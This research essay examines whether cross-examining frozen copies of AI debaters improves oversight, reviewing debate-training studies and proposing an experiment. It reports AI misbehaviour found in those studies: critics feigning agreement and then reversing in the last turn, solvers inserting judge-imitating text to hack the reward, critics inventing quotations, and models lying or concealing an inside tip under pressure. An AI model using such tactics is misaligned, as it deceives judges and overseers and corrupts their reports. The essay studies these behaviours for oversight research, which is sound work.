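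Cross-examination may still have an equilibrium. Barnes and colleagues write only that they "think" it lacks one. The team game has none because every move has a counter, which might not be true of a debate. If honesty wins at least half the time against every other strategy, two honest debaters have no reason to change, and their copies need no secret because they can all report the same truth. Instability seems a greater risk when the trainer assigns one debater a false answer, because that debater has to choose among flawed arguments, each with its own counter. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose their own answers, even if both chose the same one, so that nobody is forced to lie. This may also make cross-examination more stable.

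A dishonest debater could pick a reading of its claim at random and write it in its private notes for its copies to report. This does little harm if the examiner asks for the reading before objecting.

Training may not reach an equilibrium even if the game has one, and it won't necessarily collapse if the game has none. A trainer can check for cycling directly by having recent versions of each debater play against slightly earlier and later ones. The DeepMind researchers did this and found no clear cycles, but their debates didn't include copies.

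### Critics that agreed first and condemned later

Two 2026 studies trained language models through debate, but neither let debaters question frozen copies. The first, published in July, is by the team whose running costs were the earlier worked example. A proposer solved a competition mathematics problem, a critic attacked the solution, and a judge decided whether it was valid. In a longer version, the proposer replied to the critic, and the critic responded again before the judge decided. Both debaters were Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B.

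The team compared training with short and long debates against training on the judge's verdict alone and training on the true answers. Accuracy on held-out problems rose with all four methods. With the weak judge, the final accuracy of both debate methods fell between that of the other two, as the team had expected. With Qwen as the judge, the four methods did not clearly differ, probably because Qwen judged almost perfectly from the start.

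After about 50 training steps on the longer debate with the weak judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply, mostly because the judge was rejecting correct solutions. Critics had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer debate, they often began by agreeing that the solution appeared correct, then declared it incorrect in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The team blamed the fact that the critic earned reward only for rejections and moved last.

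Solutions improved while verdicts got worse. The team attributes this to the proposer still having a reason to give its best solution, even though the judge would probably reject it. A model can still learn from a noisy reward if correct solutions win slightly more often than wrong ones. But these results come from one random seed, and the team put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the judge-only baseline. They also didn't test a critic that stays fixed during training, so it isn't clear how much the adversarial training contributed.

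### Google DeepMind's capped critic

The August study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used harder problems and stronger models. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and voted eight times on each debate. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

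Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that imitated the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy peaked and then fell. With Bob, accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
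|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points between the judge and the true answers, or about 45%. The researchers consider the stability more important than the higher peak, which seems right because nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop on a task without known answers. The comparison pools three judge-only runs and four debate runs, but the top figure comes from a single run.

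These results depended on limiting Bob's critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, though Bob's hidden reasoning had no limit. In early runs without the word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Accuracy collapsed in those runs, according to the researchers' post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The researchers think debate training leads to hacking the judge by default unless something restrains the players, but they acknowledge that a short critique may leave out a subtle error.

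Even with the limit, Bob was not always honest. Under one version of the prompt, he was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but training on the reward led him to attack them anyway. He pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and shortening its responses, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question. A rebuttal from Alice helped with the weakened judge but made no difference with the normal one.

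The researchers accept some of this because they keep only Alice's first solution when training ends. They let Bob lie as long as his attacks make Alice more accurate. The same standard would apply to frozen copies. Cross-examination could make the debates more honest without improving the solutions, or improve the solutions but leave the debates unpleasant to read, so an experiment should measure the quality of both.

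In another of their experiments, they fixed Alice's solutions and trained Bob with the true answers. Bob quickly learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict. An examiner might likewise learn to find a contradiction long before it learns to convince the judge that the contradiction matters.

### Would questioning the critic's first turn help?

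In the longer July debates, the proposer could question copies of the critic taken right after its first turn. If the critic had written that the solution appeared correct, the proposer would ask, "Which steps, if any, do you think are wrong?" Copies that had decided the solution was correct would answer "none", and the proposer could quote them in its reply. The critic would then have to contradict its copies to call the solution wrong.

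But the critic's first turn already contained the same contradiction, and the weak judge still sided with the critic. Quoting ten copies that repeat the critic's statement adds little for such a judge. The copies are more useful if a program acts on their answers. The program can ask copies of every critic the same question, record the steps they list, and deduct points if the critic's final turn attacks a step the copies had accepted. Suppose a late reversal raises the critic's chance of winning from 40% to 80%, and the program detects 80% of reversals. The deduction must then be worth more than half a win for a reversal to lower the critic's expected score.

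An honest critic may find a real error late, so the rule should allow a new objection if the proposer gets a chance to answer it. A trained critic would also adapt, and some ways it could adapt would be hard to stop.

| What the critic does | What its copies would probably answer | What questioning achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees, then condemns | "No step is wrong" | A program can detect the reversal |
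| Stays neutral until the last turn | "I'm not sure yet" | Little, unless the rules restrict new objections |
| Condemns from the start | A specific step, whether or not it's wrong | The proposer gets a definite claim to refute |
| Doubts everything | A long list of steps | Little, unless the rules limit the list |

The third adaptation is the most likely, because critics in the shorter debates learned it without being questioned. Their copies would consistently give the same bad criticism. Cross-examination can penalise a change of position, but the critic's reward would still favour rejecting correct solutions. A trainer would have to change the reward, for example by rewarding the critic for agreeing when the solution is right, which requires a way to check the solution.

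The July team suggests simpler remedies for the reversal, such as having both sides write their final statements simultaneously, or penalising the critic if the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. Another option is to give the critic only one turn. Elasky and colleagues found that most of the benefit of debate at test time came from the critic's first message, though they don't extend this to training. DeepMind's basic debate gave Bob a single turn, so a late reversal was impossible. Even there, Bob could question a copy of Alice about a skipped step before attacking it. In the version with a rebuttal, Alice could ask a copy of Bob where in her solution a supposed quotation appears.

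Nobody has trained debaters using copies in any of these ways. The two teams don't explain why they left copies out, but there are plausible reasons. Debate training was already hard to balance without copies, which add computation to every step and require software that can branch in the middle of a debate. Mathematics problems are also convenient because a program can check the final answer, but they probably contain fewer of the shifting definitions that cross-examination was meant to catch.

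### Best-of-N as a cheaper test

A team can try a protocol without updating any weights by using best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several responses and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used this in 2026 to imitate debate training. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge then scored each complete debate by estimating the probability that the solution was correct.

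The program can vary how hard each player tries to win without generating anything new. If it draws n solutions at random from a pool of N and keeps the best, the solution ranked r from the bottom survives with probability

```
(r / N)^n − ((r − 1) / N)^n
```

With N = 50, the top solution has a 2% chance of being selected when n = 1 and an 18% chance when n = 10. The critic's ranking is reversed because its goal is a low score from the judge. The program calculates how each solution fares against the critic's selection, applies the proposer's selection to those results, and then measures how often the selected solution is correct.

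Arcadia Alignment tested 28 questions from programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. A rebuttal round raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Giving the proposer more thinking tokens worked less well than debate on programming and puzzles but better on proofs.

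Using the strongest critiques helped barely more than using ordinary ones. In a follow-up analysis, extra critiques helped mainly because the program could average over them. This benefit seems to conflict with the DeepMind study, where preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without one. Both results could be right, because best-of-N puts much less pressure on the proposer than a full training run, and a fixed critic may work well until the proposer learns to exploit it. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that stronger critics may matter only then.

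The method can't fully predict the effects of training. It can select only behaviour that the model already produces occasionally, so it might miss a reversal that a critic learns over 50 steps. It also treats each question separately, while training can teach one trick that fools the judge on all of them. To save money, the debaters had no private reasoning. Even so, the full set of debates cost about $500 per question, and each further round multiplies the number of model calls.

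A first test of frozen copies could be smaller. With 20 solutions, 20 critiques of each, five questions per critique, ten copies per question and one closing statement per question, it would take about 24,400 model calls. At the same price per call, that would be roughly $230 per test question. The team could compare questioning frozen copies with asking the live critic the same questions, and with the simultaneous final statements that the July team proposed.

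The program should score each copy's answer by its average result over many different continuations from the same snapshot. If it kept whichever answer won a particular debate, it would be selecting that answer using information about what came later. Answers selected by their average tend to protect the debater whatever the examiner does next, so reading them would give an early idea of the evasions that full training might teach.

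## What experiments with language models have tested

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a language model debater questions a copy of its opponent restored to an earlier point. I searched the preprint server arXiv twice for that set-up and once for studies that question a model in separate sessions. I found only proposals, such as the one in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, and theory, such as the theorems of Brown-Cohen and colleagues and the formal model in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. I didn't search forums or the wider web, so an informal trial may exist.

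The closest experiments each include only part of the protocol. Some restore a model to an earlier point and question it there, but have no debate. Others have a debate, or at least an examiner, but question a model that has the whole conversation in its context.

### A cloned game of Twenty Questions

The closest study with copies used a guessing game. In *Lying to Win* (2026), Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues told a model to secretly pick one object from a short list, such as apple, banana, orange and pear. A script asked a few yes-or-no questions that left three to five objects possible. It then copied the conversation once for each remaining object and asked each copy about a different one ("Is your selected object an apple?"). If the model has picked an object, exactly one copy should say yes. The researchers counted a game as deceptive if every copy said no.

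In a single conversation, the player had only enough turns to ask about all but one of the objects, so a model could deny each of them and then claim the last. Copying the model prevents this because the player can question copies about every object, and no copy has access to the others' denials.

The researchers ran the game with three sets of instructions. The first gave only the rules. The second added that the model would lose if the player got a "yes" to one of the identifying questions. The third included a threat of immediate shutdown if the model lost.

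| Share of games in which every copy said no | Rules only | Told how it loses | Threatened with shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 1.28% | 26.72% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 0.32% | 42.00% |

The middle column most resembles a debate, where a debater tries to win but nobody threatens it, and its values are almost zero. This suggests that an instruction to win may not be enough to produce the behaviour that cross-examination is meant to catch. It doesn't show that debaters would be honest, because nobody had trained these models to win, and all three are now old.

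A model might deny every object because it has none in mind, not because it is being deceptive. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* found that GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, often rejected every candidate although nothing rewarded it for doing so. The cloned game largely avoids this problem because its output format made the model write down its selected object on every turn, which gave the copies a record to consult. When given only the rules, without the threat, the copies never denied everything, so the threat seems to have caused the denials. However, the measure counts only the "no" answers, so it can't distinguish a copy that lied from one that wrote down a new object in its own branch and then truthfully denied the old one.

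Reporting the percentages with decimals also overstates their precision. Each model played about 300 games per condition, but these were reorderings of ten lists, with randomness turned off, and 120 of the games used the same five planets.

The game has no opponent or judge, and a script supplies the questions. More importantly, the copying happens at the end of the game, so no attack comes afterward that could be hidden from the copies. The study supports the idea that separate copies can expose a contradiction that a single conversation would not, but it can't show whether a copy that hasn't seen an attack answers differently from a debater that has.

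### What a restored copy can report

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested what copies can report using two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model was shown ten numbered options and told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". As with the unwritten numbers in Bulls-and-Cows, there was no choice to recover, and the models' later answers were spread over the ten options. When the context stated a secret choice, the models assigned that choice about 99.9% probability, and in a separate check both recovered its value in all 160 cases.

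Shkolnikov also let the model pick an option at random and added that pick to the conversation. Later answers matched the pick in about 99% of branches. This result supports having debaters write private definitions before each statement.

In the Hangman study, which used a longer exchange, models that saw only the public conversation passed a consistency test in 2–12% of 50 games. When the researchers kept all the private reasoning, the pass rate rose to 82–98%. In the medical diagnosis game, the pass rate with the reasoning kept ranged from 16% to 82%, so a full record doesn't guarantee that a model will use it consistently.

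In another of Shkolnikov's tests, Gemma and Qwen read a log and answered a factual question about it, such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. Under normal sampling settings, a false answer was possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false. If that share held for each model, about 5% of all Gemma's answers and 1% of Qwen's were false, even though the log contained the correct answer. An honest debater's copies could easily give false answers as often.

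The second result comes from a simulated stock trader that had acted on an inside tip and had to report to a manager. With no money at stake in the answer, Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't already know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. These gaps were 59 and 25 points when the questions were framed positively, but only 8 and 1 when they were framed negatively. A copy may therefore answer more frankly if the question implies that the examiner already knows the answer, so an experiment has to control for this.

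### Resetting a model after a lie

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, used something close to frozen copies to detect lies. They had a model state a falsehood, then asked it 48 yes-or-no questions, resetting the context to just after the lie before each new question. A simple statistical classifier used the answers to estimate the probability that the original statement was a lie. They trained the classifier on lies by GPT-3.5, and it also worked on other model families, on models fine-tuned to lie, and on lies that came up in simulated sales conversations.

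The questions were the same for every lie, and some were nonsense ("Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?"). Such questions can't reveal which part of a statement is under suspicion, so they avoid the leak that is hardest to prevent in cross-examination. But the classifier outputs only a probability, which can't show a judge whether "displacement" included the air, or which step of the argument fails as a result.

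Pacchiardi and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 stood by its lies in more than 80% of follow-up questions, and in more than 90% when its prompt had it think the lie through privately first. Restored copies might repeat a false claim just as reliably, so looking for contradictions could miss it. The classifier doesn't need a contradiction, so a team could add it to a debate as an extra signal, but it wasn't tested on lies that a model had learned through reinforcement learning.

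### An examiner and a witness who remembers

Unlike the copying studies, *LM vs LM*, the 2023 study by Cohen and colleagues, used an examiner that writes its own questions about a model's claim and reacts to the answers. The researchers used ChatGPT, GPT-3 and LLaMA-7B on four sets of general-knowledge questions. They report that the method caught over 70% of false claims, and that more than 80% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught between 18% and 36% of false claims.

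The questioned model had no side to defend and wasn't frozen. Each prompt included the output of the earlier rounds, so the model could see the previous questions and fit its next answer to them. Seeing them probably did little harm here, since the aim was to find honest errors, but a dishonest debater would use the same information to keep its answers consistent.

An examiner can have high precision and still wrongly reject many correct claims. When ChatGPT examined LLaMA-7B on PopQA, one of the four question sets, its precision was 84.9%, and it caught 73.6% of the false claims. But only about 249 in every 1,000 of LLaMA's claims were correct, and ChatGPT wrongly rejected about 98 of those, or 39%. When ChatGPT examined itself three times on TriviaQA, another set, and took a majority vote, the precision was almost the same, at 84.5%, but it wrongly rejected only about 4% of correct claims.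 Most of the difference comes from how many claims were correct to begin with. An experiment on cross-examination should therefore report directly how often questioning counts against an honest debater.

In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the questioned model had also given a wrong answer during questioning. Cohen and colleagues suggest that such a model may hold a set of false beliefs that agree with one another. The examiner did better on claims that a model had made up on request. In single examinations, ChatGPT rejected 84–98% of the claims it had made up, though some were easy to dismiss, such as the statement that Fontenay is in Antarctica.

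In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later tried to improve the questions. Their program breaks a model's explanation into short statements of subject, relation and object, looks for pairs that should fit together, and has a language model turn them into yes-or-no questions with an expected answer. Human raters gave full marks to 45% of the output from the best version, against 38.3% when a language model wrote the questions unaided. Another 30% of the attempts produced no usable question. Asking for more questions at once raised the average failure rate, from 27.5% for one question to 52.2% for three.

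The study tested older models on only 20 explanations and didn't measure how many errors the questions exposed. But a question counted as good only if it could reveal a contradiction, and nearly half of the unaided model's questions were readable yes-or-no questions that couldn't. Even with perfect frozen copies, a debate would gain little from an examiner that asked so many questions of this kind.

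### Questions to debaters who have heard everything

Several debate studies let the judge question the live debaters. The debaters were people in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* and language models in two studies from 2024. For their interactive debates, Khan and colleagues prompted the debaters to answer the judge's questions "in a way that most supports your argument". The debater prompt in the other study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, has almost the same wording.

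That instruction calls for the adaptation that frozen copies are supposed to prevent, so it isn't surprising if such questions achieve little. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect on accuracy in preliminary tests with Qwen3.5-122B, and describes this as consistent with the results of Khan and colleagues. The researchers then left judge questions out of their main experiments. Carro and colleagues let the judge question a model arguing alone but describe no questions in their debates, so their comparison can't separate the effect of questions from that of having an opponent.

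These null results are weak evidence against cross-examining frozen copies, because a live debater has already heard the attack and gives one answer instead of ten. The live debater also takes questions from a judge, who may not know which word is the problem. An opposing debater is more likely to know what to ask.

### Debates without questions in 2026

The main results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* come from debates without questions. A proposer solved a problem, and a critic decided whether to agree with the solution. After two rounds of simultaneous speeches, a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the comparison format, the proposer argued alone. Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions (1 is perfect). The scores below are from their June update, which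 added mathematics.

| Task | Debater and judge | Debate | Consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
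| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

Debate helped in five of these eight pairings, by the team's count. The gains came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the critic's points instead of summarising them.

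Debate's advantage is less clear in the last column. On maths with the gpt-oss models, judges did better with debate than with consultancy, but no better than when they saw only the solution. With the weakest pair on maths, they did worse with debate than with the solution alone. So debate beats consultancy partly because the proposer's extra speeches in consultancy mislead the judge.

A commenter on the update argued that macro-F1 could favour debate, because it rewards judges for balancing their verdicts even if they are guessing. The team replied that plain accuracy was 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy in the five pairings where debate had helped. The commenter also called the set-up a "scaffolded grader" and not a real adversarial debate. This matters for cross-examination because neither side had to defend an answer it believed was false. When the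 proposer was wrong, it had usually made an honest mistake, which its copies would probably repeat.

On code, the stronger Qwen pair scored 0.833 with the speeches after the critic's opening and 0.846 without them. If those speeches don't change the outcome, there is little reason to hide them from a copy. A useful test of frozen copies needs debates in which a debater's third-round speech depends on an attack in the second round.

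Guan and Hou trained both the prover and the estimator in the prover-estimator protocol. The prover splits a claim about a long story into smaller claims, the estimator estimates the probability that each is true, and the prover picks the one to examine next. Stronger models act as the referee and check the last claim. Guan and Hou started with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and later tried versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

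Training failed. The estimator's smoothed accuracy hovered around 0.6, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the smaller claims often had little to do with the original one. Guan and Hou say this doesn't refute the protocol, but they describe the failure as structural and not a product of small scale. That seems too strong, since their own list of likely causes includes small models and shallow debates. The prover also received an update only every fifth iteration, or about 20 in a run of 100. By their own measure it barely changed from its starting point, so its behavior can't show where the incentives would lead.

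They describe no questioning of copies either. The theoretical protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* has a similar step, in which the prover is asked for parts of its proof "with no other debate context". Guan and Hou's version leaves this step out.

### The missing experiment

The experiments that involve questioning have complementary gaps.

| Study | Restored copies | Reason to mislead | Questions about a particular earlier statement or choice | Questions that react to what the model said | Separate judge |
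|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marioriyad and colleagues | yes | yes, under two of the three instructions | yes | no | no |
| Pacchiardi and colleagues | yes | yes, mostly by instruction | no | no | a classifier |
| *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Cohen and colleagues | no | no | yes | yes | no, the examiner decides |
| Khan and colleagues, interactive debates | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

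One experiment could combine all five parts. The following design is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

The debates need planted ambiguities like "displacement" in the iceberg problem, but the team should write new problems because models have probably read the answer to that one. The honest side should use the ambiguous term in a single sense, one that makes its argument correct. The team records that sense before the debate where nothing can overwrite it, like the sealed number in Kocakir and Ugurdag's game. Some debates should have no planted ambiguity, to show how often questioning finds a problem that isn't there.

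The debaters write their opening arguments once. From that point, the program runs a separate version of the debate for each step the examiner could attack, as in the earlier test for leaks. The questioning comes after the attack, so that the live debater has seen the attack and the frozen copy hasn't. Otherwise the two would differ little.

**The conditions.** The same debates then continue in four ways:

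| Condition | Who answers | What the answering model has read |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Live questioning | Ten branches of the live debater | The whole debate, including the attack |
| Frozen-copy questioning | Ten frozen copies | Everything up to the end of the ambiguous statement |
| Empty-context questioning | Ten runs without the debate | Only the question, with the statement quoted in it |

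With ten branches of the live debater instead of one answer in the main thread, the live and frozen conditions differ only in what the model has read. The live debaters and frozen copies should first answer the same fixed question. In a second run, the examiner writes its own questions, which tests whether it can find the ambiguous term unaided. Both debaters should face questioning, because otherwise the judge could learn to distrust whichever side has to answer.

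All four conditions should have the same token budget, counting what every model reads and writes. If each of ten copies writes 200 tokens of private reasoning and a 50-token answer, one question uses 2,500 written tokens. Without questioning, each debater could have 1,250 more tokens of reasoning. Arcadia Alignment similarly gave a lone proposer in its debate experiments as many thinking tokens as the longest debate transcript. The judge's reading should have its own limit.

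**The outcomes.** Judge accuracy is the main one, but it can't explain why a condition wins or loses. The team should also measure:

- how often the stated reading changes with the step under attack
- how often a dishonest debater's answers contradict its argument, and how often the judge then rules against it
- how often an honest debater's answers look like a contradiction, and how often it loses the debate as a result
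- how often answers match the recorded reading, for honest debaters
- how often a model avoids giving any reading

The first of these also checks whether the experiment can work. If the live debater gives the same reading whichever step the examiner attacks, it isn't using the trick that frozen copies are meant to prevent. The near-zero middle column in the cloned game suggests that this could happen with models that have only been told to win. The team might then have to select the most evasive of many sampled arguments, or train the dishonest side.

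About 460 debates per condition would measure a false-alarm rate of 5% to within two percentage points and very probably detect a rise in judge accuracy from 60% to 70%. The debates should cover as many different questions as possible, because repeating a few questions would make the results look more certain than they are.

If frozen copies beat live branches, the advantage comes from hiding the attack. If the two do equally well and both beat debates without questions, asking questions is enough, and a team can skip the snapshots. If frozen copies do only as well as empty contexts, the ordinary meaning of the words settles most disputes. If extra reasoning does as well as any form of questioning, the simplest debate is the best use of the budget.
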